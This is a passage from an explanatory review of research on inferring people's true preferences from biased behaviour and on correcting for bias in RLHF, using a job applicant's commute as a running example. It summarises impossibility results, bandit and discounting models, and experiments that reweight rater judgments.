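| Greedy | To do whatever they in fact do: accepting scores 1 and declining 0 | Picks the highest score |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid whatever they in fact do: accepting scores −1 and declining 0 | Picks the lowest score |

None of these is any use to an adviser. The greedy pair implies that the applicant has never made a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that every choice they have made was a mistake.

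Applying p to R in a compatible pair gives the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs needs only that program and a few more lines, so all three are about as short as a compatible pair can be.

A sensible account of the applicant is probably much longer, because it has to include the size of every bias, and those sizes depend on what is being judged. In anchoring experiments, an irrelevant number (the last digits of a person's social security number) changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify such amounts for commuting, salaries and everything else.

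Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, and they support this with evidence about human judgment. American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky tested people on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. A list of somebody's biases therefore also contains information about the culture, personality and history of whoever wrote it. This matters for ownership, because a system's "corrected" picture of the applicant would partly reflect the system's designers.

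Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. For any decision model p, define −p as the model that does with a reward function what p does with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Even if the sensible account of the applicant were the simplest of all, its exact opposite would be nearly as simple, because writing it as a program takes only two more minus signs. In the opposite account, the applicant detests a high salary, enjoys three hours of travel a day, and reliably chooses what they like least.

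One objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and every other pair has a very long code. This seems like cheating, since the inventor would already need to know the sensible pair. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem. Neither does limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the decision model, because every degenerate pair makes one of the two trivial. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but an opponent could build other degenerate pairs that spread the complexity more evenly.

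### What has to come from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any system that infers wants needs normative assumptions, meaning premises about wants or mistakes that observation can't supply. They note that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with plenty of data, would be enough to infer what people want.

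In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet that Bob has made with great confidence. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is likely to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both explanations lead her to call.

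If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code to find out what she wants. She wants money if the code estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, and she wants Bob if it reads his behavior and calls when she is likely to lose. Even this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labeled the corresponding parts of a human brain.

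In practice, we would probably watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. This is close to the philosophers' procedure, since we fill a gap in her information and then observe her choice. But we have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. Methods that adopt a particular model of human bias rely on much more detailed assumptions of the same kind.

Advertising makes it even less clear whether a want is a person's own. Suppose a shopper buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. We could say that the shopper was rational and really wanted the product in that situation, or that the advertisement disabled their judgment without changing what they wanted. Both descriptions predict the purchase, so a company can't show from its sales figures that it gave people what they wanted.

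### A fixed bias can look like a different world

Theorem 1 allows very strange decision models, but *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that at least one ordinary-looking bias also leaves no trace in behavior. In the paper's model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail with fixed but unknown probabilities. An observer sees the choices, but not the outcomes or how the user interprets them.

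Suppose the applicant has taken the job and can travel by train or bus. A train trip goes well with probability 0.8 and a bus trip with probability 0.4, but the applicant doesn't know these probabilities. They learn by Thompson sampling, a standard method. Before each trip, they draw a success rate for each option from their current beliefs and choose the option with the higher draw, then update their beliefs after the trip.

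The applicant's perception is faulty in a fixed way. They perceive a good trip as good with probability u and a bad trip as good with probability v. If μ is the true chance of a good trip, the chance that they perceive one is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, this gives:

| | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a good trip (μ) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Good trips perceived as good (uμ) | 0.72 | 0.36 |
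| Bad trips perceived as good (v(1 − μ)) | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Perceived chance of a good trip (ν) | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Suppose another commuter has no bias but lives in a town where the train goes well 78 percent of the time and the bus 54 percent. Both commuters start with the same beliefs and the same chance of choosing the train on the first morning. Whichever option they choose, they have the same chance of perceiving a good trip, so their beliefs change in the same way with the same probability. The same reasoning applies to each later morning. By induction, any given sequence of choices has the same probability for both commuters, over any number of mornings.

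No method can therefore distinguish the biased commuter from the unbiased one by their choices. A detector that labels the unbiased commuter "biased" with probability q gives the biased commuter that label with the same probability. It is wrong about the unbiased commuter with probability q and about the biased one with probability 1 − q, and at least one of these is a half or more. In simulations, the detectors that Biechy and colleagues trained were right 50 percent of the time, as the proof implies.

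The bias does little harm in this example because the train still comes out ahead, though its lead over the bus shrinks from 40 points to 24. If we set u = 0.3 and v = 0.8 instead, the perceived chances become 0.40 for the train and 0.60 for the bus. The commuter will then tend to settle on the bus, and an observer who sees only choices can't distinguish this commuter from someone who sensibly takes the bus because it really is better.

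An observer who also knows the outcomes can infer preferences much more reliably. In the simulations, an observer who saw the rewards gradually worked out which users were biased. In the applicant's case, the missing data on punctuality are easy to get because railway companies publish them, but there are no published data on how pleasant the applicant found the ride.

### Withholding rewards to expose a bias

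Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which the distortion depends on what the user already believes. The user perceives every success correctly but tends to reinterpret failures as successes, more often as confidence in the option grows. In one setting, a user who expects an option to succeed 90 percent of the time notices only (1 − 0.9)² = 1 percent of its failures. Such a user may stay with a worse option forever. After 1,000 rounds in one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

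An observer who can interfere can use the same stubbornness to detect the bias. The observer picks an option and withholds its reward several times in a row. Suppose the user begins as if they had already seen five successes and one failure, and so expects success 83 percent of the time. After 16 withheld rewards, an unbiased user has counted 5 successes in 22 attempts and expects success 23 percent of the time. A user who perceived all 16 failures as successes has counted 21 in 22 and expects success 95 percent of the time. The unbiased user will probably now try something else, while the biased user will probably choose the same option again.

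Biechy and colleagues prove that, for a user whose bias and initial confidence are strong enough, a finite number of withheld rewards brings the chance of a wrong verdict below any chosen level. In one example, they could guarantee this with 260 rounds. In simulation, 16 rounds were enough for nearly complete separation when the observer could dictate the choices, and 27 when it had to wait for the user to pick the option. But the waiting version imposed about 40 percent fewer failures on unbiased users.

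These figures come from an extreme case, however, in which the biased user notices at most one failure in a hundred, whatever they believe. As the researchers weakened the bias, the two kinds of user became harder to tell apart, and in some settings even 600 rounds were too few to do so.

Withholding rewards can fail completely against a fixed bias. Suppose v = 0, so that the biased commuter sometimes perceives a good trip as bad but never a bad trip as good. This commuter and the unbiased one in the other town then both see every forced failure as a failure. Their choices remain identically distributed, so the observer cannot tell them apart.

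With v = 0.3, as in the table, the biased commuter would perceive about three out of ten forced bad trips as good, and the unbiased commuter would perceive none as good. Biechy and colleagues do not calculate how much the commuters' later choices would differ as a result, and it is an open question which interventions would identify such a bias. It is also unknown whether anyone could detect confirmation bias by watching alone, since the proof that watching fails covers only the fixed kind of bias.

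Even where the test works, it seems unsuitable for use on people in this form. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They also point out that finding a bias doesn't correct it, and that persistence may reflect a correct belief. A commuter who keeps trying the train through a week of cancellations may know that the strike ends on Friday. Calling this commuter biased requires another normative assumption, about what the commuter should have concluded.

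### What economists can still identify

Economists have worked on a closely related problem since the 1980s. In dynamic discrete choice models, a person makes a series of choices with the future in mind, and a researcher tries to recover the person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how heavily they discount the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work alongside its counterpart in machine learning.

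What choices reveal directly is a difference in total value. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in situation s, including everything the person expects to follow, and π(a | s) for the probability of choosing it. In the standard model, with suitable units,

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

If the applicant accepts offers like this one 80 percent of the time, accepting is worth log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 more than declining. The researcher then has to divide each total among present rewards, expected later rewards and discounting, but there are far too many unknowns to do so. With ten situations and two actions, Rawat and Rust's formulas leave 211 quantities to recover from only 10 freely varying choice probabilities. The researcher can always set each action's reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. Like the greedy pair, this fits the behavior perfectly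 but is generally wrong.

An invented example shows why this matters for informed desires. Suppose a job applicant believes that the train is on time 80 percent of the time, and declining the job is worth 5 points to them. One explanation of their choices is that accepting is worth 6 points in itself, perhaps because of the salary, and free evenings are worth nothing. Another is that accepting is worth nothing in itself, but an evening at home, which they get only if the train is on time, is worth 7.5 points. Accepting is then worth 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 points. Both explanations predict the same choices because they give accepting the same total value.

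Suppose the applicant learns that the train is on time only 60 percent of the time. Under the salary explanation, accepting is still worth 6, so the informed applicant takes the job. Under the evenings explanation, accepting is worth 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5, so the informed applicant declines. The two reward functions differ by what Ng and colleagues called potential-based reward shaping, which moves reward between the present and the future without affecting behavior as long as the expected consequences stay the same. Correcting a belief changes the expected consequences, so both explanations can fit the past record perfectly and still leave open what the person would choose if better informed, even in the simplest case of instrumental correction.

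Researchers can recover more if they know one of the missing pieces:

- *Beliefs, when the rewards are known.* Anderson and colleagues studied professional tennis players, assuming that a server wants to win the game and nothing else. They could then estimate what each server believed about the effect of serving in different directions, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained some poor choices.
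- *Rewards, when the beliefs are known.* Researchers usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and also that the reward of one action in each situation is known. For readers of serialized fiction, Lee and colleagues set the reward of giving up on the story at zero.
- *Rewards up to a constant, from two environments.* Cao and colleagues proved that this is possible when a researcher can observe the same person in two settings where actions have sufficiently different consequences.
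- *Some predictions, even when the rewards remain uncertain.* In the invented example, an immediate signing bonus worth 2 points raises the value of accepting to 8 under either explanation.

Tennis is a favorable case because almost everyone agrees on what a server wants. If we knew as much about what the applicant wants, we would hardly need to infer it. The usual assumption that beliefs match the true probabilities has a worse drawback here, because it leaves the applicant with no ignorance to correct and the informed-desire procedure with much less to do.

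Extra assumptions can sometimes also identify a bias, such as present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes immediately. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) investigates how far researchers can estimate this bias if they restrict the utility functions, for instance by assuming that certain differences between situations don't affect the immediate utility of a choice. Given the discounting, only one set of utilities accounts for the choices. But an estimate of how heavily the applicant weighs a signing bonus doesn't settle whether that weight is a mistake, since someone who grew up poor may have good reasons to value money in hand.

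Rawat and Rust conclude that strong prior assumptions about rewards and beliefs are unavoidable, and that predictions about new circumstances depend on assumptions that are hard to check. They also find relatively little work on people who are not fully rational, the group debiasing inference is meant for.

### Ideal states that nobody can reach

If a system can't infer a person's preferences from flawed choices, it could try to bring the person into a state where their choices are no longer flawed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why this would also fall short. The paper uses "cognitive state" to mean everything about a person that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A state is *reachable* if some course of action by the AI system could lead the person into it.

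The applicant after a good night's sleep and a look at the timetable is in a reachable state, as is the applicant after a trial week, but no conversation, however long, would turn the applicant into the ideal observer of moral philosophy. Carroll and colleagues quote Brandt's 1959 description of this observer as fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm, and note that Roderick Firth also required omniscience.

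Because the ideal state is unreachable, nobody can record any judgment that the applicant would make in it. A system has to extrapolate those judgments from the applicant's ordinary ones, which requires a model of how ordinary judgments go wrong. This raises again the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Carroll and colleagues base their claim that ideal states are unreachable on what the ideal demands rather than on a proof, though a proof is hardly necessary when the ideal includes omniscience.

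A designer can settle for the best reachable state, but then has to decide which state that is. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would hate this (−100 points), but after exposure he would welcome more of it (+100 points). Most readers would trust his earlier preference. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with exercise classes that he dreads and later loves, with the same numbers, many would trust his later one. Since the mathematics is the same in both cases, it can't determine which preference to trust.

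### What changes when people can be asked

Most of these results concern an observer who only watches. A system that can talk to the applicant could ask whether they would still want the job if it took up their evenings. They would say yes if the salary explanation is right and no if the evenings explanation is right. The system could also ask how often they expect the train to be late and check the answer against the published figures.

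Current training methods make only limited use of this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF identify only differences in reward, and only within the range of answers that people compared. The learned reward also depends on how developers combine different people's judgments. If a rater prefers the more exciting description of the job, that choice doesn't show whether the salary or the evenings made it exciting.

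Theorem 1 also applies to asking people what they want, because giving an answer is an action. For any set of wants, some decision model would lead the applicant to say exactly what they said. Answers become evidence once we assume that people who say they care about their evenings usually do. That is also a normative assumption, but it is fairly modest, and the applicant would probably accept it, whereas we can't expect them to accept a numerical model of their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's reports of their own values, so even with this assumption, a single reply about the evenings would be weak evidence.

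## Experiments in modeling bias and ignorance and removing them

Behavior alone can't show which of the applicant's choices were mistakes, so a system that removes mistakes has to assume something about how people go wrong. Researchers have tried out such assumptions for about a decade. Some write a particular bias into the decision model, and others have a neural network learn the bias from examples. One recent method uses a language model to pick out judgments that look biased.

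Many working systems simply assume that people choose well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The assumption is probably good enough for driving routes, since someone who wants to get home quickly usually takes a fairly quick road. It works much less well for someone who smokes every day and wishes they didn't.

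### Donuts and a vegetarian cafe

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the example of a smoker to explain the problem with systems that treat every mistake as random noise. Random mistakes cancel out over time, but the smoker makes the same one every day, so such a system infers that they like smoking. Evans and colleagues therefore built two systematic errors into their decision model.

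One is false belief, and the other is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means a more impatient person. The value drops steeply at first and then more slowly, so someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and then switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this switch, while a *sophisticated* person does and plans around it.

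In the experiments, simulated people walk around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. Each restaurant has one payoff on arrival and another a step later, which allows for food that people enjoy and then regret. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a donut is worth 8 on arrival and −4 afterwards, a meal at the vegetarian cafe is worth 4 and then 8, and k = 1. The map has two identical donut stores, and the short route to the cafe passes the second.

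| | First donut store | Second donut store | Cafe, short route | Cafe, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Value without discounting | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Value as seen from the start | 1.20 | 0.93 | 1.57 | 1.24 |
| Value as seen one step from the second donut store | – | 2.67 | 2.60 | – |

Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the short route because 1.57 is the highest value in its row. When she is one step from the second donut store, the donut looks slightly better than the cafe, and she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that the short route would end in a donut worth only 0.93 to her now, so she takes the long route.

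The system has to work backward from Alice's path to her tastes. Suppose it knows everything about her except x, the cafe's later payoff. She set out for the cafe, so 4/7 + x/8 must be more than 1.20, which makes x more than 5.0. She then gave in and ate the donut, so 4/4 + x/5 must be less than 2.67, which makes x less than 8.3. The cafe meal is worth between about 9 and 12.3 to her in total, at least twice as much as the donut.

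In reality the system doesn't know the other quantities either. It considers many complete descriptions of a person, each with particular beliefs, tastes, impatience and randomness, and scores them by Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

Alice's path could then mean that she is naive or that her choices are very random. If the system doesn't assume that she knows the area, it could also mean that she didn't know the first donut store was open.

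In one test, the same person ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, reaching the cafe by a route that avoided temptation. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe visit only as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the three episodes to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 percent) thought the person preferred the cafe. That is close to an even split, but a simple count of meals would have favored donuts.

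Background knowledge strongly affected what people inferred. In another experiment, 120 participants first saw evidence that the walker liked the cafe and knew the area, then rated temptation as the best explanation for paths like Alice's and Beth's. When other participants saw such paths without this background, they more often wrote that the walker had a false belief or liked one donut store better. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

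These experiments compare the model's inferences with human guesses about an imaginary person, so they show that the two are somewhat alike. They can't show that either is right, and Evans and colleagues name a better standard of comparison as a priority for later work. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that there are several ways to formalize planning with hyperbolic discounting, and the modeler must pick one. The modeler also decides that Alice's undiscounted values are her real ones. Critics of preference purification would ask why her preferences when she left home should outrank her preferences at the donut counter.

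### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use the term *inversion problem* for the general difficulty developers face when they want to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but have data only on behavior. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, but converting that time into a distance requires the physics that relates the speed of sound to the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, no matter how many recordings there are.

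Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to manage it by buying a few small bags. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out and orders more, and soon the shelves are full of large bags. The pantry predicts what the owner will eat very well, but the owner would happily give the pantry away.

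Kleinberg and colleagues support the argument with an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. The News Feed algorithm gave lower ranks to posts by friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India), even after the auditors accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked, users valued the two groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show the same pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they click on posts. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These findings fit the idea that the feed had learned from people's automatic reactions, although people may also give researchers more even-handed answers about race than they believe.

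They propose practical remedies. A developer can compare quick behavior, such as clicking, with slower behavior, such as reading to the end or writing a comment, and look for content where the two differ. A company can also ask a small sample of users what they want on reflection and apply the answers to similar users. For example, it might find that 50-year-olds regret the Doritos and that teenage athletes don't. This costs much less than asking everyone, but a 50-year-old who doesn't regret the Doritos would have a pantry stocked to suit other people's preferences.

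Partial corrections can still be useful. Search engines improved when their designers accounted for people's habit of clicking on the top results. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, but they admit in a footnote that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

### Learning the bias from data

Writing a bias into the model by hand works badly if it is the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several nights without sleep. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing all night and delete the draft so that they can do it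 again.

Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn how people plan. They simulated people with various biases moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Since the impossibility theorem rules out learning both the wants and the biases from behavior alone, they added assumptions. Both methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One method also received the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 examples, learned the planning style from those, and inferred the rewards in the rest. The other received no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal. It trained the network to imitate an ideal planner, then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together to fit the behavior.

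Each method's score was the share of the greatest possible true reward that an ideal planner collected when acting on the rewards the method inferred. On average across twelve kinds of simulated people, a network that assumed perfect planning scored 67.0 percent, and one that assumed good planning with random noise scored 79.7 percent. The learning methods scored 89.5 percent when some rewards were known and 86.4 percent when none were. For simulated people who were both naive and noisy, for example, learning with some known rewards scored 98.5 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for assuming random noise.

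But a neural network is an imprecise planner. After observing simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planning model collected 98.1 percent of the reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards collected 86.9 percent. The exact model was very fragile, though, and collected only 8.7 percent after observing people who planned well but acted with some randomness.

The supplementary results contain something that Shah and colleagues hardly discuss, and it illustrates the inversion problem better than the pantry does. They also measured how well each method predicted people's moves after the walls had changed. For people who planned perfectly, the results were:

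| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of possible reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no starting assumption about planning | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network that starts as an ideal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planning model | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted people's behavior best was almost useless for inferring what they wanted, while the least accurate predictor inferred it best. This is partly harmless, because several moves are often equally good and a method can predict a different one from the one the person chose. The first row is more worrying because, without a starting assumption, the network could settle on any combination of planning style and wants that fitted the behavior, and the one it settled on was wrong despite fitting well. A company that tested the methods only on their predictions would have chosen this network.

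The extra assumptions are also hard to meet outside a simulation. The applicant may well misjudge commuting and salaries in different ways. To use the method with known rewards, a developer would need past decisions where everyone agrees what the applicant wanted.

### When a wrong model is worse than none

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They simulated people with eight kinds of departure from rational choice, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave an observer the correct decision model. In small random environments, every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting at which the observer learned more from the biased person than from the rational one.

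The driving example shows why. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so an observer can't tell from the merge how much they care. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they care a lot about speed and stays in line if they don't. Identifying the right one of the four possible sets of wants takes log(4) ≈ 1.39 units of information. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead supplied 0.004 units, while watching one who planned three steps ahead supplied 0.696, about enough to cut the four possibilities to two.

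This advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume that a systematically biased person was rational apart from random noise, the inference was sometimes worse than no inference. Suppose there are 64 possible sets of wants, as in their random environments, and the observer starts by giving each a probability of 1.6 percent. If watching the person lowers the probability of the true set to 0.5 percent, the observer is further from the truth than before.

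The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many of the simulations, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that treated mistakes as noise. A system that knew people underestimate how much they will mind a commute might therefore help the applicant, even if it didn't know how large this applicant's error was. It would still have to know that the applicant makes this mistake.

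Chan and colleagues also explain why they used simulated people. To test such a method on real people, researchers would need to know what the participants really want, which they could learn only from the participants' behavior or answers to questions. Either could reflect the biases being studied. A method could then score perfectly by making the same mistakes about the participants as the researchers did.

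Preferences are also hard to infer when people's ignorance fades with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose average losses shrink to nothing as they learn, and shows that, in general, their behavior reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. From a year of trips, a system could infer that the applicant prefers the train to the bus. But it might not be able to infer how much they would mind the bus, which an adviser needs to know when the trains are on strike. Stronger assumptions about how people learn allow more precise estimates.

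### What raters believe about the system

The same problems arise in RLHF, where the behavior consists of judgments about pairs of outputs. Developers usually assume that a rater chooses output 1 over output 2 with probability

P = logistic(β(r₁ − r₂)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two outputs by the rater's own standards, and β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. If β is 0, the rater chooses at random. If β is 1 and the first output is better by 2 points, the rater chooses it 88 percent of the time. The formula accounts for carelessness, but not for a careful rater who has the facts wrong.

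A rater may approve of a travel plan because they think the system checked the timetable, when it didn't. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes to treat such approval as approval of what the rater believed the system had done. The system would then learn that the rater likes plans based on the timetable. Some ambiguity about what the rater wants remains even if the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly, and in practice the developer would have to estimate those beliefs too.

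Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study raters' beliefs about what a system can do. A rater might compare two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short cliff road and the other on a longer inland road. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues keep the logistic formula but replace the rewards with the value of each action given how the rater expects the car to drive. They prove that, in a simple setting with error-free choices, a mistake of size δ in the rater's estimate of an action's value lowers the trained system's performance by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With γ = 0.9, a mistake of 2 points lowers performance by at most 20 points.

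In the simulations, raters judged paths for an agent, and the share of its moves that were random varied. When none were random, raters who knew this produced a trained agent that scored 7.92, while raters who thought half were random produced one that scored 3.47. When half were random, raters who knew this produced a score of −7.36, and raters who assumed perfect control produced −8.45. But when a tenth were random, raters with the correct belief produced a score of only 1.47, while raters who wrongly assumed perfect control produced 3.11.

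They also tested whether such beliefs influence real raters. Before comparing 15 pairs of driving clips, some participants saw the car drive well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw neither. Each pair contained a faster drive and a more cautious one. Each group had 46 people after the researchers filtered for attention and balanced the groups. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory clip. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

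This is an unusually clear case of instrumental correction, because nobody tried to change how much the participants cared about speed or safety, and a developer can check a belief about the car against its driving record. But the developer still chooses the clips. Dandekar and colleagues count the practice as honest calibration if the clips are a representative sample of how the car currently drives, and as manipulation if someone selects them to steer the answers.

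### Reducing the weight of suspect judgments

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the rewards in the formula alone and change β. Their system gives each judgment its own β, which depends on how biased the judgment looks to a language model:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is the estimated probability that the judgment reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a rater whose judgment has D = 0.2 gets β = logistic(3) ≈ 0.95, and one whose judgment has D = 0.8 gets β = logistic(−3) ≈ 0.05. If one output is 2 points better than the other, the formula predicts that the first rater will choose it 87 percent of the time and the second only 52 percent, so the second rater's choice is almost no evidence of which output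 is better.

During training, each judgment pushes the estimated reward of the chosen answer up relative to the other answer's. When the two estimates are equal, the strength of the push is β/2. Suppose that three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the pushes total 1.5 toward the biased answer and 0.5 toward the correct one, so the system learns the bias. With the weights above, the totals are about 0.07 and 0.48, so the system learns the correct answer.

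The experiments used two sets of multiple-choice questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to provoke biases. One, called BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, and the other has about 29,000 on 29 biases. A typical question describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second answer, which can't be more likely than the first. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to one correct and one biased answer. They then generated the judgments themselves instead of collecting them from people, usually choosing the biased answer three times as often as the correct one.

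They then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on these judgments. Before training, it answered 42.4 percent of the test questions in the larger set correctly.

| Correct to biased judgments in training | Correct answers with β = 1 throughout | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These are large effects, and setting β to other fixed values or to random ones didn't produce them. The method also improved a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8 to 60.0 percent, and performance on an unrelated test of truthfulness hardly changed. On BRU, the adjusted version reached 49.2 percent, compared with about 10 percent with a fixed β. But each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about the same, and with only 21 test questions the improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically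 significant.

The results depend heavily on how well the language model that estimates D recognizes each bias. On the larger set, it picked out the biased answer of a pair 82.2 percent of the time. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that it recognized more than 85 percent of the time, but by one point at most for the four that it recognized less than 55 percent of the time. When the researchers added noise to the estimates, the adjusted weights still helped more than they harmed with recognition down to 57 percent. But the researchers calculated this from the weights and didn't train a new model on them.

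### Judgments with no answer key

A low β means that a judgment is treated as unreliable, but it doesn't show what the rater would have preferred without the bias. In the example with four raters, the correct answer came from the fourth. If all four had chosen the biased answer, the adjusted system would still have learned it, but from a weaker signal. So the method works by giving more weight to other people, or to the same person when their judgment is more reliable. Suppose the applicant compares two descriptions of the job and picks the one that dwells on the salary, and the language model flags the choice. The system then learns what makes a good description mostly from other raters, who may never have been short of money.

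The questions also have right answers, and the language model needs to recognize them. When Horter and colleagues adjusted β according to whether the question was of a kind that provokes bias, without considering which answer the rater had chosen, accuracy on BRU fell to 9.4 percent, no better than with a fixed β. The benefit therefore came from judging the answers, and since every pair contained one correct and one biased answer, finding the biased answer was the same as finding the correct one. On the larger set, the researchers also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types that the language model tended to score backwards, and reversed its scores for those. Nobody could make this correction for a question like "Should I take this job?", because nobody has the labels.

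Choices between present and future rewards may be especially difficult. In *CogBias* (2026), a separate study, researchers instructed three language models to avoid bias. The models' average accuracy rose from 17.7 to 24.3 percent on questions about framing, but fell from 42.8 to 21.8 percent on questions about hyperbolic discounting. The study suggests that such instructions may interfere with sound rules of thumb. The applicant is largely choosing between money soon and free evenings later, so a language model that handled such choices this badly would be a poor judge of whether the applicant was being impatient.

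Ignoring suspect judgments also has drawbacks, because a biased judgment can still contain information about what the rater wants. With the settings that Horter and colleagues used for the larger set (k = 30 and θ = 0.4), a judgment with D = 0.8 gets a β of about six millionths, which effectively deletes it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that deleting examples in which raters seemed to favor bold type or lists reduced the bias somewhat but made the resulting reward model substantially worse at recognizing good answers in general.

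Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but answer that they reinterpret people's judgments only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defense for the Linda question, where most people would probably accept the correction once somebody explained it. It is weaker for a taste or a life plan. No experiment has established how much a person should care about money, and Rawls thought that even a want with an unfortunate history could belong in a rational plan.

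All these methods make only instrumental corrections. Suppose the applicant's old fear of poverty makes a high salary attractive in itself. A system can model that attraction as a want and try to satisfy it, or model it as a bias and remove it from the estimate without making the applicant any less afraid.

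## Experiments in showing people the consequences first

A developer can also give people the missing facts before asking for their judgment. This is the machine version closest to the vivid representation that Brandt asked for. Some researchers have used it to train chatbots, by showing evaluators simulated outcomes before they rate the chatbot's advice. Others have shown patients films of an illness they might develop, or had young people talk to simulated older versions of themselves.

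### Why immediate ratings reward rosy advice

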